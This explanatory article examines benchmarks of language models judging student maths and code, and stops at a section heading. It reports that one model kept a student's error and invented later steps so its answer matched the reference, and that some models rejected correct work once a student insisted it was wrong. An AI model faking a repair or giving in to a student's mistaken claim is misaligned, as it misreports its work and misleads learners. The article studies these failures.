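# Can language models detect and correct errors in student work? Error detection benchmarks and the problem of over-correcting

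## What finding and correcting an error means, and how it is scored

Error detection in student work means deciding whether an answer, a program or a piece of writing contains a mistake. Intelligent tutoring systems have long done a narrow version of this by checking each step a student enters against rules or solution paths that their designers wrote in advance. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, don't need these rules or solution paths. They take in the problem and the student's work as text, or sometimes as a photograph, and produce a verdict, an explanation or a corrected version. Students already rely on them. In a Boston University course on statics, the mechanics of structures at rest, the share of students who had never used a language model for their coursework fell from 33% to 6% during one semester of 2026, according to *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis,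 Jahedazad et al., 2026).

A marker can accept wrong work, which leaves the student with the mistake, or reject correct work, which leaves the student doubting something they had understood. Rejecting correct work is one form of over-correction, and rewriting more of the student's work than the mistake requires is the other. Researchers study these failures with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items whose correct verdicts are already known. What a benchmark can reveal depends a good deal on its items and its scoring formula.

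### One wrong step, four tasks

One problem is to find the product of the coordinates of the midpoint of the line segment from (1, 1) to (−7, 5). A worked solution follows.

1. The midpoint is (h, k), where h = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and k = (y₁ + y₂)/2.
2. So h = (1 + (−7))/2 = 6 and k = (1 + 5)/2 = 3.
3. The product is 6 × 3 = 18.

Step 2 is wrong because 1 + (−7) is −6, and half of that is −3. Step 3 multiplies correctly but starts from the wrong number. The answer should be −9.

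Helping the student here involves four tasks. Error detection is deciding that the solution contains a mistake. Error localisation is identifying where the mistake is, in this case step 2 and, more exactly, the value of h. Error correction, or repair, changes h to −3 and carries the change through to −9, leaving the student's method alone. Feedback is what the student is told, and it may well leave out the repair. A good teacher might only ask what 1 + (−7) equals.

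Singh, Nambi and Vineet (2025), in *Exposing the Achilles’ Heel*, gave this solution to two OpenAI models. GPT-4o marked it wrong and rewrote step 2 to reach −9. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted the solution and returned 18.

Correcting a student's solution is easy to confuse with solving the problem again. A model that ignores the student's work and writes its own solution ending in −9 has the right answer but hasn't corrected the error. A rewritten version of the student's solution can also reach the right answer without fixing the error. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) asked models to correct students' solutions with small edits, and gave them a reference solution, meaning one known to be correct. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model tuned for solving problems, often left the first mistake in place and added false deductions later so that the last line matched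 the reference.

A model can be good at judging whether a solution is correct but much worse at locating the error or giving feedback on it. *MathEDU* (Hsu, Tang and Yen, 2025) collected solutions that university students wrote on paper and had three experts in mathematics education mark them. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, reached an F-score (a combined measure of accuracy) of 94.66% at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but it picked out the same wrong equation as the experts in only 41.98% of cases. The experts rated its feedback 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3. GPT-4 rated o1-mini's feedback 4.70 out of 5, so a feedback score also depends on who gives it.

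Detection scores can also stay nearly the same while the share of correct final answers changes a lot. Singh and colleagues tested GPT-4o on easy word problems and hard entrance-exam problems, using a mixture of correct solutions and solutions with errors deliberately added. It scored 0.74 out of 1 for detection on the easy set and 0.79 on the hard set, but its final answers were right 100% of the time on the easy set and only 38% on the hard one. OpenAI's o1, a model that spends longer reasoning, got 86% of the final answers right on the hard set, but its detection score of 0.80 was about the same as GPT-4o's.

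*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) scores the tasks separately. GPT-4o scores 0.37 for finding the first wrong step but 0.84 for "mistake correction". The correction task requires a line of reasoning that ends in the right number after a student has proposed a wrong one, so a model can pass by solving the problem again without finding the student's error. Even so, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, reached the right number in only 19% of these dialogues, though it solved 91% of fresh problems.

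All of these models are at least a year and a half old, but newer ones are also better at detecting errors than locating them when the work is long. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) covers records of AI agents at work, which are far longer than homework solutions. On software engineering tasks, GPT-5.5 reached an F1 score of 69.9% at recognising failed runs. Two large open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5-397B, identified the exact point of failure 17.9% and 19.1% of the time, and the proprietary models did about as poorly.

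### The two forms of over-correction

A false alarm occurs when a model marks correct work as wrong. Some come from the model's own calculation errors, and others from requirements that nobody set. In tests by Hsu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 often failed students who had the right answer but had skipped some intermediate steps. A model may also reject a valid alternative, meaning a correct step or solution that differs from the reference solution.

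False alarms can also occur in solutions that are wrong overall. Some students in the same collection stopped before the end, but what they had written was correct, so the teachers usually marked no equation as wrong. The o1-mini model marked some anyway. It correctly judged the whole solution wrong but reported an error the student had not made.

Rewriting too much is harder to measure. Suppose a model is given the midpoint solution and responds to the bad value of h by replacing all three steps with a different derivation. The new version is correct, but the student can no longer see which line was wrong and may conclude that the midpoint formula was the problem. A test that checks only the final answer would count this as a success, so a test for over-editing has to compare the model's changes with the smallest change that would have worked. Srivatsa and colleagues came closer to this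 by having people judge whether each corrected solution was correct and kept the student's style. Excluding Qwen2.5-72B-Math, the corrections were accurate in over 93% of cases and stylistically faithful in 87%.

### Four outcomes and the formulas built on them

A yes-or-no verdict on a piece of work can end in four ways.

| | The model accepts it | The model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The work is right | Correct work accepted | False alarm |
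| The work is wrong | Missed error | Wrong work caught |

The common measures are all ratios of these four counts:

- False alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct work accepted)
- Missed error rate = missed errors ÷ (missed errors + wrong work caught)
- Recall = wrong work caught ÷ (wrong work caught + missed errors)
- Precision = wrong work caught ÷ (wrong work caught + false alarms)
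- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)
- Balanced accuracy = (recall + share of correct work accepted) ÷ 2

Recall is the share of real mistakes that the model finds, and precision is the share of the mistakes it flags that are real. F1 is high only when both are high. It equals 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + false alarms + missed errors), so it doesn't count correct work that the model leaves alone.

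This can make F1 misleading. MathTutorBench's detection task has 2,004 solutions, half of them wrong. A program that answered "wrong" every time would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, giving an F1 of 0.67. GPT-4o also scored 0.67. It may well have been using a better method, but we can't tell from its F1. Balanced accuracy handles this case better because a program that gives every item the same verdict always scores 0.5.

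*Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) uses balanced accuracy to measure how well models detect flawed reasoning behind right answers. Such reasoning occurred in only 1.6% of the responses from real pupils, so a model could miss every case and still have high overall accuracy.

That 1.6% is a base rate, the share of the examined work that contains the mistake being looked for. The base rate affects a marker's results more than most people expect. For example, suppose a hypothetical model catches 90% of wrong solutions, wrongly flags 10% of right ones, and is given 100 solutions at a time.

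| Wrong solutions in 100 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are true | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 8 | 69% | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 32% | 0.47 | 0.90 |

The model is the same in every row. When 20 of the 100 solutions are wrong, a student whose work it flags has probably made a mistake. When only 5 are wrong, the student has probably made none. For a flag in the last row to have even odds of being correct, the model would have to flag only about 4.7% of the right solutions (4.5 out of 95). Catching all 5 errors instead of 4.5 would hardly help. When most students are right, the false alarm rate matters more than the catch rate.

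In measured results too, the share of rejections that fall on correct work rises as errors become rarer. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six current models review short programs, explain each rejection and propose a fix. The models caught 99% of the buggy programs and rejected 5.9% of the correct ones. At those rates, 12.1% of rejections fall on correct code if 30 programs in 100 are buggy, and 34.7% do if 10 in 100 are.

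Benchmarks usually set the base rate of errors by design, and seldom at a level that resembles a classroom. Half of MathTutorBench's solutions are wrong, as are six in seven in the mixed part of Singh and colleagues' set. About a quarter of the solutions that Hsu and colleagues collected are wrong, a share that came from people doing problems. Because F1 depends on the base rate, a score from one of these sets does not carry over to another, or to a school.

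The positive class is whatever a test is looking for, and papers on error detection differ on what that is. *The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) treats misconceptions as the positive class, so a correct student whom the model wrongly flags is a false positive. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) treats correct code as the positive class, so a correct program that the model rejects is a false negative. *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small models as judges of answers, follows the same convention as Jin and Chen. A high false negative rate can therefore mean that a model misses mistakes or that it reports mistakes that aren't there.

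The choice of positive class changes the scores as well as the names. In the last row of the table above, the same verdicts give an F1 of 0.47 when wrong work is the positive class and 0.94 when right work is. Farrag, who was repeating Jin and Chen's experiment, avoids the ambiguity by writing "false rejection" and "false acceptance". For student work, "false alarm" and "missed error" serve the same purpose.

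### Where the wrong work comes from

Researchers test a model's marking on mistakes made by real students, simulated students or other models, or on mistakes they insert into correct work.

Real students' work has the mixture a marker will face, including slips, gaps and half-finished attempts, but it is slow to collect, and experts have to agree on what went wrong. Hsu and colleagues ended with 4,048 solutions, 998 of them wrong, but only six students wrote them, so individual habits show in the results. The best model the researchers trained for the task matched the experts' choice of wrong equation in 61% of cases for one student and 22% for another, who wrote longer solutions. Real work can also cover few questions, as in Imran and Bulathwela's dataset, where 20,964 responses answer just 15.

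A simulated student is a language model that writes student answers for an experiment. It is inexpensive and can supply mistakes for an exercise that no class has yet attempted. Taken one at a time, these mistakes are realistic. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) mixed real beginners' faulty programs with ones written by Claude Sonnet 4, and their annotators judged 84% of the model's programs to be human work. The annotators also rated the model's errors as more plausible than the students' errors, 4.27 against 3.78 out of 5.

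The mix of simulated errors did not match the mix of real ones, though. Faulty conditions and off-by-one mistakes made up 68% of the simulated errors and 37% of the real ones. Programs with several faults at once, or with an approach that could never have worked, mostly fell into a residual category, which held 28% of the students' errors and 7% of the model's. This is partly because Keramati and colleagues had asked for exactly one logical error per program. They describe the result as an idealized novice.

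Simulation does even worse when it has to follow a particular student. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could write the pupil's next turn in real tutoring conversations. Where the real pupil had made an error, models working from a prompt made the same error about 1% to 3% of the time, and models trained on such dialogues did so 5% to 8% of the time. StepVerify, a widely used set of wrong solutions to word problems, also relies on simulated students, so scores on it reflect performance on plausible mistakes more than on the mistakes of any real class.

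An injected error is a mistake that the researcher puts into correct work on purpose. The advantage is that the researcher knows the error exists and exactly where it is. Apostolakis and colleagues generated worked solutions to 200 problems about trusses, the triangulated frameworks used in bridges and roofs. Where a solution contained a suitable step, they made incorrect versions of it, each with one corrupted operation. They made versions with a sign error in the first equation for 163 problems, and versions with reversed labels for whether a bar is in tension or compression for 52.

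Inserting errors by rule makes it certain what the errors are, but it also makes them predictable. The sign error always came at step 1, and the labelling error came at step 2 in 49 of 52 problems, so a model could partly guess the location. Rules can also produce changes that are barely errors. Singh and colleagues used six rules and acknowledge that two of them, reordering the steps and deleting one, add no explicit mistake. A model that accepts a solution with an obvious step left out may be marking sensibly, but the benchmark will still record a missed error.

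The last source of errors is models' own mistakes. Singh and colleagues ran small models on the same problems, kept the solutions that ended in a wrong answer, and had volunteers check that the reasoning was faulty. These errors arise naturally and carry through later steps, as a student's would. But they come from the models' misunderstandings, which may not include those of students, such as the belief that subtracting always makes a number smaller. Model solutions are also sometimes labelled as student work. Srivatsa and colleagues, for example, use the term "student solutions" for those in PRM800K, a large set of competition mathematics solutions with each first error marked.

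### Why a test needs right work in it

GPT-4o's F1 score was 0.94 on the small models' mistakes and 0.80 on the injected ones. Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to the way natural mistakes spread through a solution and leave more traces. That may be true, but unlike the injected set, the small models' set contains only wrong solutions, so a program that rejected every solution would get a perfect F1 on it.

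The same limit applies to any test made only of wrong work. Both of Srivatsa and colleagues' collections contain only wrong solutions, and the prompt asks for the first error, which implies that there is one. Such a test can measure localisation properly, but it cannot produce a false alarm rate because it has no correct solutions to flag by mistake. If a developer tunes a tutor only on wrong work, any change that makes it find fault more often will look like progress, even if it would also flag more correct work.

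Apostolakis and colleagues tested thirteen recent models on the truss benchmark, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1. On solutions that contained an error, the models caught it and named the right step in 90.4% to 100% of cases. Testing only on these solutions would have hidden much of the difference between the models.

The researchers then gave the models correct solutions, each with a message from a student who insisted that the work was wrong and asked where the mistake was. They counted only problems that the model had solved correctly on its own, to distinguish giving in to the student from being unable to solve the problem. Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution in 1.6% of those cases. The open model GLM-5.3-Flash did so in 50%, although it had detected and located more than 90% of the injected errors.

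A model may make those rejections because it defers to the student or because it doubts correct work whoever asks, and the design cannot separate the two causes. Students who submitted spoiled solutions merely asked whether they were right, but the benchmark has no run that pairs this question with a correct solution. Jin and Chen use a cleaner design that varies only whether the work is correct. For each of more than 700 programming tasks, they ask the model the same question about a correct program and a buggy one, with the same written requirement.

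Pairs like these are a sound test only if the program labelled correct has no errors. Farrag added Java versions to Jin and Chen's set, removed the doubtful items, and ran further checks on the 424 programs still labelled correct. At least 79 of them failed on some valid input. In many of those cases, a reviewing model had already detected the defect, and the benchmark had scored the detection as a false alarm.

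## Word problems: finding the first wrong step

Much of the research on locating mistakes in school mathematics relies on one dataset, StepVerify. Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, collected 1,002 wrong solutions to word problems and had teachers mark the first wrong step in each. They wanted to build a better tutor, and reasoned that a tutor can't give much useful feedback on a mistake it has misread. Two later studies used the same data to measure diagnosis for its own sake.

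### Teachers mark a model's mistakes

The problems come from GSM8K, a popular collection of multi-step grade-school word problems. GPT-3.5, not pupils, wrote the solutions. For an earlier dataset of tutoring conversations, researchers had the model solve each problem 50 times, with enough randomness for the attempts to differ, and kept the most common wrong solution.

In one problem, Carl sells watermelons for $3 each and goes home with $105 and 18 watermelons, and the student must find how many he started with. He sold 35, so he started with 53. In the wrong solution, the 18 watermelons are the ones he sold. They would have brought in $54, which leaves $51, and dividing by 3 gives 17. The arithmetic is correct, but the teacher classed the mistake as a misunderstanding of the question and noted that the 18 watermelons were unsold.

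Mistakes of this kind are common in the set. Srivatsa and colleagues classify 28.6% of the errors as misunderstandings of the question and 24.0% as quantities that the solution leaves out or wrongly adds. Only 12.8% are calculation errors, so a model that just rechecked the arithmetic would find about one mistake in eight.

Daheim and colleagues hired the teachers through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. The teachers had 12 years of experience on average and could see a reference solution. They marked only the first error, because later ones often follow from it. A second teacher also marked a tenth of the solutions, and agreement between the two was 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because teachers sometimes chose different steps, a perfect score against these labels isn't a realistic target for a model.

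To make the correct half of StepVerify, Daheim and colleagues had a model rephrase the reference solutions in a student's voice. These solutions stay close to the textbook route, so they can't show whether a model would reject an unusual but valid solution. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026), three open models rejected 76% to 85% of such solutions to linear equations.

### Checking the work before replying to it

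Daheim and colleagues split the tutor's job into two steps. A verifier first judges the student's solution, and then a separate model call, given the verifier's output, writes the reply.

The simplest verifier gives a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. Another gives the number of the first wrong step, or 0 if there is none. A slower version checks one step at a time and stops at the first one it judges wrong, but this helped only one of the three models. The verifier can also write an error description, a sentence on what went wrong.

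Another approach, step alignment, uses an algorithm to pair each of the student's steps with the reference step closest to it in meaning, then list the steps that are missing or extra. The best version agreed with human alignments 61% of the time.

The table gives scores for the yes-or-no verdict and the step number. The verdict score is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong solutions. "With solution" means the model also received a worked solution that a model had generated beforehand.

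| Model | Verdict, alone | Verdict, with solution | First wrong step, alone | First wrong step, with solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on this data | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

When given a worked solution, GPT-3.5 judged almost perfectly whether a student's solution was correct, but it still often misidentified the first wrong step. This makes sense, because the model may only need to compare the two final numbers to judge correctness. To find the step, it has to follow reasoning that may be laid out quite differently from the worked solution.

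Without the worked solution, these models erred mostly by accepting wrong solutions. GPT-3.5 had an F1 of 0.66 on right solutions and 0.52 on wrong ones. On a set that is half right and half wrong, these scores imply that it accepted about 77% of the right solutions and caught only about 43% of the wrong ones. By the same calculation, Llama 3 70B accepted about 91% of the right solutions and caught about 44% of the wrong ones.

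A verifier's output improved the replies. In one problem, a breakfast plate has two eggs and twice as many strips of bacon as eggs, and 14 customers order it. The simulated student counted 6 strips per plate and got a total of 84. The correct total is 56, with 4 strips per plate. Without a verifier, GPT-3.5 replied that there was a small mistake, but then gave 84 as the correct total. When given a description of the error, it pointed out that each plate has 4 strips and asked the student to work out the total again.

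Four teachers rated replies to 40 conversations without knowing which system had written them. When GPT-3.5 was given a description of the error, the share of its replies that identified the root of the mistake rose from 30% to 57.5%. The share that were factually correct rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, and the share that gave the student something to do without revealing the answer rose from 30% to 45%. When GPT-3.5 was given only an error category, such as "misinterpreted the question", the share of correct replies fell to 22.5%.

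These gains are large, but the measurement is rough. The rise from 30% to 57.5% amounts to 11 conversations, and the raters agreed only weakly, with kappas between 0.13 and 0.25. They also rated only 45% of human teachers' replies as correct, which makes it hard to know what a good score would be.

The benefit depends on a correct diagnosis. Replies built on Llama 3 70B's error descriptions were on target 82% of the time when the description was correct and 42% when it wasn't. The descriptions were also less accurate for longer problems. Llama 3's were correct for 87.5% of problems with three solution steps and 50% of those with five, though these groups are small.

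### Three tasks from the same solutions

MathTutorBench (Macina et al., 2025) builds three tasks from StepVerify and also tests ordinary problem solving. In the correctness task, the model judges whether a solution is wrong. In the location task, it gives the number of the first wrong step, or 0 if there is no error. Both use the full balanced set of 2,004 solutions. The "mistake correction" task uses 1,002 conversations in which a student has proposed a wrong answer.

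| Model | Solving | Correctness (F1) | Location | "Mistake correction" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| SocraticLM 7B | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| A program with one fixed answer | – | 0.67 | 0.50 | – |

The GPT-4o row is probably mislabelled, because Macina and colleagues' list of exact model versions includes GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model from July 2024, but not the full GPT-4o. LearnLM-1.5-Pro is a version of Google's Gemini tuned for teaching.

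The last row follows from the benchmark's design, though the benchmark doesn't include it. Half of the 2,004 solutions contain no error, so a program that always answered 0 would get half of the location task right. Of the eight models that Macina and colleagues tested, only LearnLM and Llama 3.1 70B did better than that. GPT-4o scored 0.37. Even if all of its right answers had been on correct solutions, it would still have failed on 26% of those solutions, presumably by naming a step that had no error. The location score therefore doesn't distinguish false alarms from errors placed at the wrong step.

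Training a model to tutor can make it worse at diagnosing student errors. SocraticLM, which is Qwen2.5-Math 7B further trained on tutoring dialogues, has a correctness F1 of 0.05 and caught only about 3% of the wrong solutions.

The "mistake correction" task checks only the model's final number, not whether it repairs the student's work. In one problem from the benchmark, Margaret wants two croissant sandwiches for each of 24 people, and croissants cost $8 for 12. She needs 48 croissants, so she pays $32. The student correctly gets 48 sandwiches, then doubles the number again and ends with $64. A model that solves the problem itself and gets $32 would pass without mentioning the doubling. The task is still useful because it measures whether a student's wrong answer misleads the model. LearnLM's score fell from 0.94 on fresh problems to 0.74 on this task.

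*From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) ties the correction more closely to the diagnosis. Its benchmark, KMP-Bench, covers mathematics from kindergarten to grade 8. The model first judges whether a solution is right and identifies the first wrong step, then writes a fully corrected solution. One score combines the correction, the first wrong step and the stated reason for the error, so a model that only re-solves the problem gets only part of the credit.

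### What a look at the answer key adds

Teachers usually mark with an answer key. Srivatsa and colleagues tested whether models also benefit from one, using two sets made up entirely of wrong solutions: StepVerify, which they call VtG, and the 2,077-solution test portion of PRM800K. The PRM800K problems are harder, and their solutions average 13 steps, compared with 6 in StepVerify.

Each model tried to identify the first wrong step under three conditions. The first provided only the problem and the student's wrong solution. The second added the reference solution. The third replaced the reference with a corrected version of the student's solution, which the same model had written beforehand by making small edits with access to the reference.

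A reference solution is often hard to compare with a student's. In one example from the paper, the student takes six steps and introduces an unknown x, while the reference takes three steps and has no unknown. The two share no intermediate results until the student's fourth step. A corrected version that keeps the student's layout should make the first difference easier to see.

The tables give the percentage of first wrong steps that each model named exactly, next to its accuracy at solving the underlying problems. These are the results on StepVerify, where a random guess is right 18.3% of the time:

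| Model | Solves the problem | Problem and student's work only | With reference solution | With corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 81.0 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.8 | 49.1 | 58.0 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 92.2 | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 83.1 | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 83.9 | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 |

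On PRM800K a random guess is right 9.5% of the time:

| Model | Solves the problem | Problem and student's work only | With reference solution | With corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.2 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9 | 24.5 | 34.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 76.2 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 87.3 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |
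| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 85.4 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |

For all models except Qwen, the reference solution added between 4 and 15 points, a modest gain considering that the models no longer had to solve the problems. The corrected version helped the weakest model most. Llama 3 70B gained another 12 points on StepVerify, while GPT-4o gained 1 and LearnLM lost a fraction of a point. Srivatsa and colleagues suggest that LearnLM had already learned to use the reference well from its training in finding mistakes.

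This method may be limited because a model has to find the incorrect parts of a solution before it can correct only those. Much of the diagnosis therefore happens while the model writes the corrected version, and if it misses the error then, the comparison that follows will point to the wrong place.

Qwen2.5-72B-Math often kept the original mistake in its rewrites. Human checkers judged only about 70% of the rewrites sound, well below the other models, although they checked just 15 per model. In the example that Srivatsa and colleagues print, the model got the step right when it solved the problem on its own.

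Faulty corrections can't explain everything, however. Qwen's score on StepVerify also fell from 45.0% to 30.4% when it had only the plain reference solution, with no rewriting. Srivatsa and colleagues attribute Qwen's weakness to being trained to solve problems rather than criticise solutions, but they ran no test to isolate the cause. On PRM800K, the reference solution raised Qwen's score by 6.6 points.

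On StepVerify, roughly half of the models' wrong guesses were one step away from the first wrong step, compared with about a third for random guesses. The direction of the miss depended on the kind of error. When the student had misunderstood the question, models tended to name a step much later than the first wrong one. This may be because such a mistake can look correct until the reader goes back to the question, as the opening line of the watermelon problem does, 18 × $3 = $54.

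### Six students' solutions on paper

Hsu and colleagues tested models on the 4,048 human-written solutions in MathEDU. The problems are at about the level of the GRE, the American graduate admission test, and come from a multiple-choice collection called MathQA, with the answer options removed. The models had to match the experts' verdict on each solution, their list of wrong equations, and their feedback.

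In judging whether answers were right, o1-mini had an F-score of 94.7%, Llama 3 70B 88.2% and GPT-3.5 33.8%. These F-scores are consistent with the accuracies that Hsu and colleagues report only if right answers are the positive class. About three in four answers are right, so a program that accepted every answer would score around 85%, only slightly below Llama 3 70B.

GPT-3.5 scored so low that it must have rejected more than 70% of the right answers, compared with about 23% on StepVerify by the estimate above. Hsu and colleagues trace many of its rejections to missing intermediate steps. The right solutions in StepVerify are rephrased model answers with the steps written out, whereas students skip steps they find obvious. The prompts also differed, so the comparison is not clean, but a false alarm rate measured on fully written-out solutions may be far too low for real student work.

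The middle level, listing the wrong equations, was hard for every model. The prompted Llama and GPT-3.5 models matched the experts' choice in 28% to 32% of cases. Giving them the MathQA reference solution lowered their scores, although Srivatsa and colleagues had found that a reference mostly helped. Llama 3 8B dropped from 28.4% to 11.7%, and the two larger models lost two or three points. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to the different formats of the reference and the student's work. MathQA's solutions are terse lines of arithmetic, while the students' solutions reached the models as typeset formulas. This fits Srivatsa and colleagues' view that a reference helps when it resembles what the student did.

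Some of the disagreement comes from the task itself. In one problem, two trains of equal length run in the same direction at 46 and 36 km/h, and the faster one takes 144 seconds to pass the other. The student correctly works out that the faster train gains 400 metres in that time, and stops there. But 400 metres is the trains' combined length, so each is 200 metres long. The experts marked the last equation as wrong, although it is true and the mistake is a missing division by 2. A model that marked no equation but explained that the student had stopped too early would have identified the mistake and still failed the exact-match test.

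Hsu and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on 2,836 of the solutions. Given the reference solution, it reached 94.4% on the verdict and 40.1% on the wrong equations, close to o1-mini. But the test solutions came from the same six students as the training data, and results varied widely between students.

At the third level, the experts rated feedback higher when students lacked the necessary concept than when they made calculation errors. o1-mini's feedback averaged 2.55 out of 3 for missing concepts and 1.65 for calculation errors, while the small model that Hsu and colleagues had trained averaged 2.00 and 1.10. A student who has no idea how to begin needs a correct worked explanation, which a model can write without looking closely at the student's attempt, but helping a student who slipped in one line requires finding that line.

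### Solving a problem and diagnosing a solution

The studies agree that models solve problems far better than they diagnose solutions to them. It is less clear whether the two abilities are related. Srivatsa and colleagues checked whether a model was more likely to find the first wrong step in a problem that it could solve itself. The correlation stayed below 0.2 in all 36 combinations of model, dataset and condition. They also trained a statistical model to predict which errors would be found. The most useful predictor was how closely the reference solution resembled the student's steps up to the error, with 17.9% of the total weight. Whether the language model had solved the problem had a weight of 1.1%.

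Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ProcessBench, a set of right and wrong solutions in which annotators marked the earliest error. On the GSM8K problems, GPT-5 assessed 50.2% of solutions correctly when it had solved the problem itself and 16.1% when it hadn't. The gap was larger on the harder problems.

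This result is doubtful for two reasons. On GSM8K problems, GPT-5 was right on 97.1% of the correct solutions but only 4.8% of the wrong ones, which is worse than random guessing would do on solutions of a few steps. One printed example also points to a likely cause. A solution for tan 315° contains a false statement about the signs of sine and cosine, and GPT-4 identified exactly that statement but called it step 3. The annotators labeled it step 2 because ProcessBench counts steps from 0. This looks more like a numbering mismatch than a failure to locate the error, which is how Zhang and colleagues treat it. If the mismatch happened throughout, it would account for most of the low score.

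That undermines the link with solving. If the models got almost no credit on wrong solutions, their scores mostly depended on how many right solutions each group of problems contained. The benchmark probably has more right solutions for easy problems, which are also the ones GPT-4 and GPT-5 can solve. Srivatsa and colleagues' test avoids this confusion because all of its solutions are wrong. Zhang and colleagues also report that GPT-5 solved only 30.5% of the problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. In Srivatsa and colleagues' test, the older GPT-4o solved 76% of a sample from the same source, so Zhang and colleagues' answer checking may have been faulty as well.

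There seem to be no published scores for models released in 2026 on StepVerify or on MathTutorBench's diagnosis tasks, and the newest model Hsu and colleagues tested on MathEDU was o1-mini. Current models would very likely do better on these benchmarks, since the recent models that Apostolakis and colleagues tested on truss problems rarely missed the wrong step. However, those errors were easier to guess than a student's.

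*TutorBench* (2025), a related benchmark that grades whole tutoring replies, has recent scores on a leaderboard published by Scale Labs. GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, scores 56.6%, barely above the 55.3% of GPT-5 from August 2025, and the leader, Muse Spark, scores 68.6%. Models averaged 53.4% on the part that covers identifying correct and incorrect steps in a student's work. The scores are low partly because the benchmark includes only conversations on which at least three of five strong models scored below 50% in initial testing.

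## Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

A pupil works out (−8) − (−5) by taking 5 from 8 to get 3, then answers −3 because both numbers are negative. The answer is right, but the rule is wrong, since for (−5) − (−8) it also gives 8 − 5 = 3 and then −3, when the correct answer is +3.

(−a) − (−b) equals b − a, while the rule always gives minus the difference between the two sizes, so the rule is right whenever a is at least as big as b. A student using it would get every question right on a worksheet that always put the number further from zero first, however many questions it had.

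The example comes from Imran and Bulathwela of University College London, who call this situation the correct answer trap. Comparing the last line with a known answer was often sufficient on StepVerify, but here it leads to the wrong verdict, and the only evidence of the mistake is in the reasoning the pupil wrote down.

### The pupils' explanations

Imran and Bulathwela used three classes of responses, 20,964 in total, from Eedi, a British platform for learning mathematics. Pupils answered 15 multiple-choice questions and explained their choices in an average of 16 words.

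| Answer | Explanation | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | 60% |
| Wrong | Shows a misconception | 38% |
| Right | Shows a misconception | 1.6% |

The last class, the hidden misconceptions, is so small that the 3,702 responses set aside for testing contain only 61 of them.

*Detecting Math Misconceptions* (Rittle-Johnson, Adler and colleagues, 2025) describes how experts listed the typical errors for each question and trained raters, mostly students who had taught or tutored children, gave each explanation one code. On the subtraction question, one code is "Tacking", for pupils who ignore the minus signs and add them back at the end. Two raters coded about a quarter of the explanations, and their agreement ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 on Cohen's kappa.

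Rittle-Johnson and colleagues had a model paraphrase some of the pupils' explanations to get enough examples of each error, and these paraphrases make up 27% of their full dataset. Imran and Bulathwela describe their responses as real. If any of the 61 cases are paraphrases, they may represent fewer than 61 pupils, and the 1.6% may differ slightly from the share in an ordinary class.

The three classes also exclude vague explanations. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive-Uncertainty Guided Knowledge Distillation for Accurate Classification of Student Misconceptions*, trained small models on the public version of the dataset, which labels such explanations "Neither". One pupil correctly chose 1/3 as the unshaded part of a triangle but explained only that 1/3 is in its simplest form. The raters found it hard to decide which explanations belonged in this category. The explanation "3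 of the 9 triangles are shaded simplest form is 1/3" appears twice in the public data, labelled correct once and "Neither" once. A teacher marking classwork would see many vague explanations, and leaving them out probably lowers the false alarm rate, as StepVerify's fully written-out solutions may do.

### Two questions that let the false rule through

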